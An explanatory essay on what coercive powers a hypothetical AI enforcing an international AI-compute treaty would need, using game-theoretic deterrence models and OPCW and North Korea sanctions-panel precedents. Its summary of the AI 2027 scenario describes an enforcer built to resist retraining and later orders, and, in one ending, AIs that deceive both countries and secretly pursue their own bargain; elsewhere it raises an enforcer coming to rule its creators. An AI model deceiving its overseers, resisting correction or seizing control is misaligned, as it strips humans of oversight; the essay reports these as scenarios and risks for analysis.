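# The coercive powers a treaty-enforcing AI would need, and who could grant them

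## What a treaty-enforcing AI is and what powers it could hold

A treaty-enforcing AI is a proposed system that rival states would empower to penalize whichever of them breaks an agreement. No such system exists. The proposal is meant to address an old problem in international relations, which is that no higher authority can make a powerful state comply with the treaties it signs. Parties to existing treaties therefore do most of the enforcing themselves. They monitor one another, withhold benefits, retaliate or withdraw, and each decides for itself when to do so. A treaty-enforcing AI ("the enforcer") would take over part of that work under rules the parties had agreed on beforehand.

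Most writing on the subject concerns agreements about AI itself. Suppose that two blocs of states, A and B, agree to cap the amount of computation used to train any new AI model, and that A then secretly starts a training run above the cap. Their treaty resembles a real proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations), track AI chips and check what they compute. The aim is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in every field, until developers can proceed without the dangers they now face. Governments are not close to signing such a treaty. Before the US–China dialogue on AI in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a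 Washington think tank, advised against expecting the talks to produce one.

### Why states cannot simply bind themselves

When a company breaks a contract, a court can award damages and have its officers collect them. International courts can rule against states, but they have no officers who can collect from an unwilling great power. Political scientists use the word "anarchy" for this absence of any authority able to police agreements.

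Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that anarchy alone explains less about war than his colleagues supposed. Because both sides lose lives and money by fighting, almost any dispute has some division of the stakes that both would prefer to war. He found two convincing reasons why states still fail to settle. States have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, in which a bargain may suit both sides today but one of them will have good reason to break it later.

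He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings sustain many informal bargains, but they don't help here because a single betrayal kills the victim, who then can't punish it.

Fearon's model of a shift in power makes the point exact. States A and B dispute something worth 1 in each period, and both value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If they fight, the winner has its way from then on. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and a war in any later period with the higher probability p₂. Fighting costs B the amount c_B. Once A is stronger it will demand everything that B would rather concede than fight over, and no promise A makes today can prevent this. B therefore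 does better to attack at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose, for example, that δ is 0.9, so that permanent possession of the whole is worth 10. Suppose also that A's chance of victory will rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and that war reduces B's payoff by 1. An immediate war gives B half of 10, less 1, which is 4. Peace gives B at most 1 in the opening period, if A concedes everything, and a tenth of the stakes in each later period, for a discounted total of 1.9. B therefore attacks. A permanent even split would have been worth 5 to each side, more than either expects from war. It fails only because A would not keep to it after growing stronger.

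Nobody in this model is bloodthirsty or misinformed. Fearon saw the same problem in the events of 1914, when Russia, whose power was growing, might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans but could not have made the promise believable. He thought this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he did not claim it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006) argued that the commitment problems in Fearon's article share one mechanism, whether they arise from a rising rival, the advantage of striking first, or a dispute over something that itself confers power. AI training runs plausibly belong in the third group, since a bloc that trains a much more capable model can bargain or fight from a stronger position afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this race and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive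 war before one state reaches superintelligence. No state has yet been in that position, so the claim depends on whether the theoretical model is right.

The lack of enforceable promises harms states even when they avoid war. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* counts arms races, monitoring and other preparations for hostility as a continuous loss, along with the bargains that states never make because no one would trust them.

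The enforcer would have to keep the penalties for reneging high even after A had grown stronger. If A could ignore the enforcer next year, B would have the same reasons to attack this year as it would without an enforcer.

### Four functions that an AI could hold separately

Enforcing a treaty consists of monitoring what the parties do, ruling on whether an act was a breach, deciding on a response, and carrying it out. An AI could perform any of these four functions while people performed the rest, as A's oversized training run shows.

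An AI with only the monitoring function would go through measurements from A's data centres and detect that one cluster of chips draws more power than its declared work explains. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website lists possible sources of such information: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and a facility where the treaty's agency can rerun declared workloads to check the declarations. *Article IX* of the same draft, which deals with banned research, leaves judgement to an Executive Council, to which the verifiers report what they learn.

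Human inspectors might instead collect the evidence and give it to an AI that only ruled on it. That AI would need to decide, for instance, whether two training runs count as one when the second continues training the model from the first. It would have no sensors and no way to punish anyone.

Another AI could choose the response once a human council had found a breach. It might set a fixed fine for every week the run continues, and leave banks and governments to impose it. An AI that could only carry out decisions would wait for the council's signed order and then cancel the permissions A's chips need to operate, provided their hardware is built to require them.

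At each hand-over from one function to the next, somebody can stop a mistake, but A's friends on the council can also block a penalty that A deserves. If a single system performs all four functions, a reading on a power meter can lead to A's loss without anyone's consent.

### Treaty-following AI restrains its own user

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a similar-sounding system that works quite differently. A treaty-following AI is a state's own AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself on instruction. It generally obeys its user but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. The article calls a treaty that serves as the reference text for such agents an "AI-guiding treaty". It describes the arrangement as a self-executing commitment, because B need not catch and punish A's agents for breaking the cap if those agents will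 not break it. The appeal is partly political, since states may resist the monitoring that an ordinary AI agreement would require. Ordinary agents might also look for loopholes, whether or not they were ordered to.

In the example, A's officials tell their treaty-following agents to prepare the larger run, and the agents decline. The agents take no further action against A, such as freezing its money or damaging its data centres. A can still do the work by hand, or with agents that lack the constraint, so B's confidence depends on knowing which agents A uses. A treaty-enforcing AI, by contrast, would act on A from outside and against its will.

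The article would attribute the conduct of treaty-following agents to the state that deploys them. But if several states set up an enforcer together, no single state would be deploying it, so they would have to agree on who is legally responsible for a wrongful penalty.

### Early proposals for a jointly built enforcer

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses treaties between very powerful rivals in its chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which several powers with advanced AI coexist. Bostrom asks whether such powers could unify by agreement, and he identifies the cost of monitoring and enforcing the agreement as one of the main obstacles.

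*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues more generally that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the intellectual work that people do, could preserve a detailed statement of its goals without loss, carry out the intentions behind it, and prevent the disruptions that ended earlier regimes, such as foreign intervention and the deaths of leaders. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it might pursue its purpose for millions of years. Those powers could make upholding a treaty its purpose. An institution this durable would meet the requirement that follows from Fearon's model, since it need not weaken while A grows, but it would also preserve any errors in the treaty's drafting.

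The most concrete description of a treaty-enforcing AI is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated scenario of AI development with two alternative endings, and in both of them an American and a Chinese superintelligence jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. In the ending where the leading American company slows down, Consensus-1's one overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, and this purpose takes precedence over later orders and attempts to retrain it. Factories then make chips that can run only this AI, and both countries replace their old chips under international monitoring, at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that the countries can replace the most important chips first, so that defecting even early on would do a country serious harm. The countries don't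 have to find every chip, because once a large majority run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

AI 2027 also considers a swap that is only 30 per cent complete. If one side defects at that point, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Secret data centres offer little protection, because later in the process the defector's own treaty-bound systems would search for them.

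The scenario is weak evidence that anyone could build such an AI. It describes binding a superintelligence to a treaty as impossible today, and as easy only after researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. In the darker ending, they have not solved it. Two misaligned AIs negotiate the terms, and people believe that Consensus-1 will look after both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it. Even in the kinder ending, the public treaty is a decoy, and its enforcement mechanism secretly upholds a private bargain between the two superintelligences.

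The same team, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a plan that relies on inspection. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the United States and China would move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go further and argue that auditors with comprehensive access to the major AI companies would be enough, without any futuristic technology. Such auditors can tell B that A has started a forbidden run, but somebody still has to penalise A for it.

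### Six levels of power and four tests

The powers that states might give an enforcer fall into six levels, in rising order of the harm they can do.

| Level | What the enforcer does about A's run | What it needs to control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tells the parties that A has exceeded the cap | Sensors or records, and a channel that the parties trust |
| Financial sanctions | Blocks A's payments or freezes its assets abroad | Payment networks, or the banks that hold the assets |
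| Forfeiture of collateral | Hands over valuables that A deposited when it signed | The account or vault that holds the deposit |
| Shutting off compute | Stops some or all of A's AI chips from working | Permissions built into the chips, or their supply of power |
| Withholding or disabling weapons | Denies A the use of certain weapons | Locks, codes or parts that the weapons need |
| Force | Attacks the data centre, through its software or physically | Cyber weapons, drones or other armed forces |

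A report hurts state A only through what other states do when they read it, so reporting barely counts as enforcement. Unlike a fine, shutting off compute can end the forbidden run as well as penalise it. States could also grant a higher power without the ones below it. For example, an enforcer with authority over A's chips might have no access to any bank.

Whether a power is worth granting depends on four tests. One is what the enforcer must control to use it. To fine A, for example, the enforcer needs control of an account with A's money in it, because a clause that obliges A to pay doesn't by itself let the enforcer take the money. Such an account is a lever, which means something the enforcer can use to impose a loss if it controls it.

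Another test is who controls the power now, because only that party can grant it. A and B may agree that the enforcer should cut off a violator's payments, but they can't give it that power if the payment network belongs to banks in a third country.

If A can unplug the sensors, bring its assets home or buy other chips, the AI's power over A lasts only as long as A tolerates it. The chip swap in *AI 2027* is an elaborate attempt to prevent this kind of escape, but it is weakest in the first weeks, when Consensus-1 runs on so few chips that a country could still back out with little loss.

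The remaining test is what else the lever could do. Almost no lever works only against treaty-breakers. A switch that stops A's forbidden training run may also stop the computers in A's hospitals and banks, and anyone who captures or misdirects the enforcer gains control of that switch. At the upper levels, the fear is that the enforcer, or whoever controls it, would end up ruling the states that created it.

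## How large a loss the enforcer must be able to impose

Detection won't deter a state that expects to gain from cheating even if it is caught. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that a would-be violator must fear consequences that outweigh its gains. Some of the consequences he examined only restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, while others leave the violator worse off. In a *Foreign Affairs* article the next year, which The Foreign Service Journal (2009) called prescient, he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough." The power a treaty-enforcing AI needs therefore depends on how much state A could gain from its secret training run.

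### What a breach is worth

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is a report about devices on AI chips that could prove how the chips are used, or restrict their use. An appendix contains a model, simple enough to work through by hand, of when two rival blocs would keep an agreement that relies on such devices. In the model, either bloc can secretly break the agreement, and once the other finds out, both race without restrictions.

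Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over an AI. Winning is worth U(W), so a U(W) of 2 means that a bloc values dominance twice as much as the present balance of power. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Neither bloc gains by defecting when

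U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The left side is the expected value of a breach. P(W|D) depends heavily on how soon the other bloc notices. If it notices at once, the race is roughly even and P(W|D) is near 0.5. A defector that builds a long lead in secret has a much better chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P(doom) of at least 0.1. They reason that blocs that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, while blocs that mainly wanted to keep what they have would be near 1. Their figure for P(doom) draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They set theirs higher because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future, and because respondents had probably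 not counted wars.

With those values the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 0.74. The main text of the report gives the limit as 75 per cent, which is a small rounding error, since at that value the product is 1.0125 and breaching is slightly better than complying.

Aarne and Petrie make a more important error when they write that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chances, once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). Setting P(W|D) to 1 in their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which matches theirs only when U(W) is 2. Suppose that U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 0.4. The published rule counts the agreement as safe because 0.4 is more than a third. Yet a defector sure of winning any race that avoids catastrophe can expect 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, compared with 1 for complying. P(doom) would have to exceed two thirds for compliance to be the better choice regardless of the defector's head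 start. The published rule is stricter than necessary for blocs with a U(W) below 2, but it makes a treaty look safer than it is for more ambitious blocs.

### Punishing a breach and making it fail

Now let U(W) be 2, P(doom) 0.1 and P(W|D) 0.75. A breach is then worth 1.35 to A and compliance is worth 1, so A will defect. Suppose the parties add an enforcer that imposes a loss L with probability p, where p is the chance that the breach is detected and the penalty takes effect. A complies only if 1.35 − pL is less than 1, so pL must exceed 0.35.

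If the enforcer succeeds half the time, L must be more than 0.7. On this scale, the difference between keeping the agreement and losing the race is 1, so the penalty must destroy most of what A has at stake. An enforcer that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would need an L of only 0.39. One that succeeded less than 35 per cent of the time would have to threaten A with something worse than losing the race.

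Instead of punishing a breach in this way, the enforcer can use denial, which makes the breach less likely to succeed and so lowers P(W|D) in the model. In the example, A no longer expects to gain from a breach once P(W|D) falls below about 0.56, even without a penalty. The enforcer could achieve this by stopping A's chips, or by warning B early enough for B to catch up. It can also combine denial with punishment, as the table shows for the same U(W) and P(doom).

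| A's chance of winning after a breach | Value of the breach | Loss needed if the enforcer succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | none |

An enforcer that acts faster can therefore rely on a smaller penalty. Cutting A's chance of winning from 75 to 60 per cent reduces the necessary penalty by more than three quarters.

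Both methods become harder as the prize grows. With a U(W) of 3 and the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, even a race from level positions is worth 1.35 to A, so warning B is no longer enough. The enforcer would have to push A's chance of winning below 37 per cent, leaving A clearly behind B. If it relied on punishment alone, it would have to impose a loss of more than 1 on A, even if the punishment never failed.

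### Punishment has to come before victory

These calculations assume that A suffers the penalty whether or not it wins. But a state with a decisive advantage could unfreeze its money, take back any collateral it had deposited, or dismantle the enforcer. In the example, A wins safely 67.5 per cent of the time. If winning cancels the penalty, A suffers it only in the remaining 32.5 per cent of cases, and L must exceed 1.08 even if the enforcer catches every violation. In that 32.5 per cent of cases, A has already lost the race or suffered a catastrophe, so it has little left to lose. The penalty therefore works only if the enforcer imposes it before the race is decided.

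*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that might be. A leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI systems, and the follower then considers advancing in secret. Gan calls the time left for an effective answer the response window. It ends when the follower would catch up with the paused leader, and at the start of the pause it lasts 12 months. The rate of detection needed to deter the follower is inversely proportional to the length of the window, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

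In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window is enough to deter the follower from attempting a breakout. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to the follower and a successful breakout 3.2, but a follower that is caught returns to an open race worth only 1. This gives the leader little protection, because a follower that attempted a breakout anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A heavier penalty would lower the detection rate needed, to about 22 per cent if an enforcer reduced the caught follower's payoff by a further 1.

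The window also shrinks during the pause, because both countries go on installing chips and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The window is 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. An enforcer that took six months to confirm a breach and act on it would be fast enough at first but too slow by the end of the second year. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the window would be only 4.4 months at the start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that states threatening to disable one another's AI projects could slow progress but are unlikely to halt it permanently, since algorithms and hardware keep improving.

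The exact dates are not very reliable because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Catching up with the leader also may not decide the outcome. In the same calibration, a leader that restarts on schedule after three years still reaches the most advanced stage first.

### The strongest party sets the standard

A penalty large enough to deter most members of a treaty may not deter the one most likely to win a race. If U(W) stays at 2 and P(doom) at 0.1, a bloc with a 55 per cent chance of winning after a breach has no reason to defect, but one with a 90 per cent chance expects 1.62 from defecting. An enforcer that succeeds half the time would have to take more than 1.24 from that bloc. The bloc is probably also better at hiding a breach and resisting a penalty, so the enforcer would succeed less often against it.

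*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the United States and China to work together to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work, with economic sanctions where necessary. Together they can put a great deal of pressure on a third country. If one of these two leading countries is the violator, however, it will not help apply that pressure, and the outcome depends on how much the enforcer can do without it.

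A weaker party can be more tempted to defect than the leader, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a leader that pauses will probably still develop superintelligence first if its rival pauses too, so racing adds little to its chances. The laggard has more to gain from racing. Suppose that the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both paused, that the winner takes everything, that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires. The paper's formulas then imply that the leader will pause as long as the laggard does, but the laggard will pause only if it thinks catastrophe at least 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. Aarne and Petrie's leader has more reason to defect because their agreement preserves the present balance of power, so complying means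 giving up its likely victory.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that in that situation the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. In the earlier example, the prospect of losing a benefit worth slightly more than 0.35 would deter A from defecting as effectively as an expected penalty of the same size.

### The case that little enforcement is needed

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a well-informed government would want to break such an agreement. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished.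 An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also be deadly to its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden progress needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, it would give a few people the means to overthrow their own government, so winning the race could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and would race only because it fears the other will. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will, so imperfect verification could suffice. They reject the idea that a treaty must rest on a readiness to bomb illicit data centres,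 and suggest that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough." They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake, which would count against an enforcer that relied on punishment.

In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, the disagreement is mainly about P(doom), while the danger to democracy would lower U(W). When U(W) is 2 and P(W|D) is 0.75, a breach is not worthwhile even without an enforcer once P(doom) exceeds one third. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to raise P(doom), but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they don't show that it reaches a third. Part of the danger they describe is that rivals would start a war to stop the project. Such a war is itself a form of enforcement, and a government that doubted its rivals' willingness to fight would give that danger less weight.

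*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets a much lower threshold. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and the treaty needs assurance but strictly speaking no enforcement. On Aarne and Petrie's scale, that ratio means a U(W) of about 1.11, and the corrected threshold of 1 − 1/U(W) is also 10 per cent. The low threshold thus depends on leaders seeing little to gain from winning. Commenters on the post questioned that assumption. One suggested that victory might be as good as catastrophe is bad, and that a leader might hope superintelligence would save him from dying of old age.

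Other models give less reason to expect restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses only whether to speed up at the expense of safety. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both are likely to speed up, although they might do better by slowing down together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In its model of the AGI race, the severity of a disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy, because a state doesn't make disaster less likely by waiting. A treaty that reliably held both sides back would change that, but A would have to believe that the treaty held B back.

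Fear of the race can even weaken enforcement. In Gan's model, the victim of a breach responds by resuming the race, but only if it prefers racing to waiting. Gan takes many of the figures from a scenario with much higher risks, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting, and its threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. An enforcer that shut off A's chips would not depend on B's willingness to take that risk.

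### What the sums leave out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, although the model treats the two as equally bad. If defeat were worth 0.3, the breach in the main example would be worth about 1.42, up from 1.35. They add that a defector with a large lead could slow down to reduce the danger, so P(doom) would deter it less than the inequality implies. Defection is also not always a clear act, since a dispute might begin with one refused inspection or some private research into defeating the chip devices.

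A government's interests can also differ from its country's. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party facing an election every four years may favour short-term policies that hurt the country later. A penalty that falls on the country after its leaders have left office might not influence them much.

False accusations limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose the enforcer punishes a real breach half the time but also punishes a compliant state 10 per cent of the time. In the main example, the penalty L must exceed 0.875 to deter A. It must also stay below 1, because an open race from level positions is worth 0.9 to each bloc, and a larger penalty would make the treaty worth less than that. If the enforcer instead punishes compliant states 15 per cent of the time, no penalty satisfies both conditions.

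## The power to report and to rule that a treaty was broken

An enforcer with only the power to report on A's secret training run could not fine A or stop its chips. Its findings could still do A serious harm, because other states might act on them.

As long as the evidence is secret or disputed, A can deny the run, and a third country that sells A chips can claim to have seen no proof. A public finding by a body that A helped set up makes both claims harder to sustain. If the third country has agreed not to supply violators, the finding also means it must cancel A's orders or break that agreement.

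A finding also helps states that are afraid to act alone. Suppose each of ten countries would impose sanctions on A only if at least five others did. Their intelligence services might convince all ten that A is guilty, and still none would act, because none would know what the others had concluded. Once all ten have read the same finding, and know that the others have too, they can agree on a response.

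### Three kinds of finding

A reporter can publish data, attribute a breach to a named party, or issue a finding with automatic legal effect. In A's case, the data might show how many chips each data centre holds and how much of their use is unexplained. An attribution would state that A's government ordered the forbidden run. A finding with automatic legal effect would oblige others to act, for example by halting chip deliveries to A, without any further decision.

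Two inquiries into a 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma show what the power to assign blame adds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning these weapons, concluded in March 2019 that a chemical attack had taken place, but its investigators had no mandate to say who was responsible. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, a separate OPCW team later held the Syrian air force responsible and identified four suspects in one of its units, without publishing their names.

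No OPCW finding leads automatically to a penalty. The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) created the power to attribute attacks in Syria. Under it, the staff send their reports to the agency's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration". The Council must bring especially grave and urgent cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, which then decide whether to act. The "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to automatic. Once a government starts the process, UN sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted.

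### What the OPCW's findings led to

A joint body of the UN and the OPCW used to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It found Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked the extension of the body's mandate in November 2017. Russia also vetoed later attempts in the Security Council to restart such investigations (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

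Countries that wanted a replacement turned to the OPCW's own conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the agency's staff identify the perpetrators. *Chemical weapons*, McLeish's chapter on the events of that year, lists Russia, China, India, Iran, South Africa and Syria among the opponents. Iran argued that the treaty gave OPCW staff no right to attribute responsibility. Russia's delegate said that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was "one of the most important elements of that competency."

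The opponents then contested the funding. In October 2018 the Executive Council failed to adopt a budget that paid for the new work, although 27 members voted for it and 5 against. The full conference passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27, after rejecting amendments from Iran and Russia.

The new investigators began work in June 2019. In their first report, in April 2020, they blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah. The OPCW's director-general then left further action to the organisation, the UN Secretary-General and other states, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrian Regime Responsible for Chemical Attacks, Finds Watchdog*. In a second report a year later, the investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Saraqib. That month, the member states censured Syria by 87 votes to 15,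 with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

Syria was the first member to lose its voting rights in the OPCW. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes the penalty as "largely symbolic". The Executive Council restored the rights in July 2026, after insurgents overthrew President Bashar al-Assad and the new government opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors, according to WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

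The findings may have made Syria harder to defend in public. Between the 2018 and 2021 votes, opposition fell from 24 states to 15, while abstentions rose from 26 to 34. But the two votes were on different questions, and support grew by only five states. Losing its vote in The Hague was a trivial penalty for a government fighting for its survival.

The findings also came late. The report on Saraqib appeared more than three years after the attack, and the fifth report, published in January 2026, concerned a chlorine attack in October 2016. An AI might analyse evidence faster, but some of the delay arose because nobody had a mandate to investigate. Once the investigators started work, they still took about ten months to produce their first report. That is longer than the 8.6 months left for a response in Gan's model of a paused AI race once the pause has lasted a year.

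### How the North Korea panel lost its mandate

From 2009, an eight-member UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea. The Council renewed the Panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal, and the Panel closed at the end of April. *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024) reported that the veto came weeks after the Panel disclosed that it was investigating arms transfers between Russia and North Korea.

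United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate. Russia's representative complained that the Panel printed biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs, and said that it "is now a weapon". The American representative answered that Russia wanted to stop reports of its own violations. South Korea's representative compared Russia's veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

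Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members had voted to keep the Panel, and China had abstained. But the Panel needed the Council's renewal to continue, and the Council's voting rules allowed the one opponent to block it. The OPCW's voting rules allowed it to gain its power despite 24 opponents.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a replacement outside the UN called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Russia can't veto its work. However, Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members appear to doubt that it has the authority of a body the Council created. The team also depends on information from its member governments and open sources. Its members have asked the Council to bring back the Panel.

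The team's reports have led some governments to act. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes the response to an October 2025 report on North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false identities. Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation, Pakistan began a legal case against an alleged forger, and Laos created a national committee to look into the scheme. The United States imposed sanctions on companies and people in Laos and Vietnam that the report had identified.

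Those measures fell mostly on intermediaries. In the three months after the report, North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency, according to the American statement quoted in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In September 2026 the team turned to North Korean workers abroad, whom every UN member should have sent home by 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 of them remain in at least 17 countries, nearly all in China and Russia. The team warned 35 governments before publication so that they could respond, but it could only urge them to act. North Korea dismissed the report as illegal. Late in October it called a joint statement by the eleven countries and the European Union a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times'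 *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### What an AI reporter would need

To report on A's training run, an AI would need data that A controls. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can't reliably learn from outside what another state's computers are doing. They judged that rules on computation in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A would have to allow special hardware into its data centres and help set up a shared facility that both sides had checked.

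*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such a check might work. Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done. The verifiers test the record, partly by rerunning some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, and then calculate whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Suppose the forbidden run needs 70 million chip-hours and A has declared 100,000 chips, which supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the AI can account for 95 per cent of that time, A would need more than 19 months to complete the run in the remainder, but if the AI can account for only half, A would need less than two months.

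The calculation covers only the chips the AI knows about. A could spread one training run across many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protection. They doubt electricity use alone would reveal what kind of work a chip was doing if a government was trying to hide it, so the power readings from A's cluster would justify an inspection but probably not a verdict.

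B might also try to frame A. Chips that report their own location use a secret key to sign the message, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. An AI that took its evidence from B's intelligence services would face the same suspicion Russia voiced about the Panel. The AI's most useful evidence would come from sensors that experts from both blocs had examined before installation.

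The AI would also need a way to publish its findings that A couldn't block. The Panel's closure is a reason to let the AI's mandate and funding continue until a large majority votes to end them. Copies of the AI in several countries could publish each finding at once, so that seizing one data centre would not suppress it. The copies would need strong protection, because an intruder who altered the AI's findings could do more damage than one who only read its files. McLeish recounts that in April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers stopped Russian agents near the OPCW's headquarters who were preparing to break into its networks.

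The treaty would have to specify who must act on a finding, what they must do and by when. For A's run, it might require chip suppliers to suspend deliveries within a week and a council to vote on other penalties within a month. It would also have to settle whether A is responsible if a private company did the run without the government's knowledge.

### Whether every side would accept a reporter

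Reporting looks like the one power that all sides could accept. A keeps control of its money, chips and weapons, and every government still decides how to respond. If the AI's report is wrong, A can publish a rebuttal before anyone punishes A. Major powers have accepted independent reporting before, as Russia and China did each time they voted to renew the Panel.

That record is less encouraging than it seems, because the Panel's main target was North Korea, which has no vote in the Security Council, and Russia ended its support once the Panel was looking into Russia's own conduct. Under an agreement between A and B, both parties would be potential targets from the start.

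Reporting is also no longer a mild power when others must act on the result. Suppose banks must freeze A's assets on the day of a finding. The AI's finding would then determine whether the freeze happens, and A would be as vulnerable to a false finding as if the AI held the accounts itself. Russia, as Syria's ally, had an interest in claiming that attribution belongs to the Security Council's coercive powers. That claim was exaggerated in the OPCW's case, but it would be accurate here.

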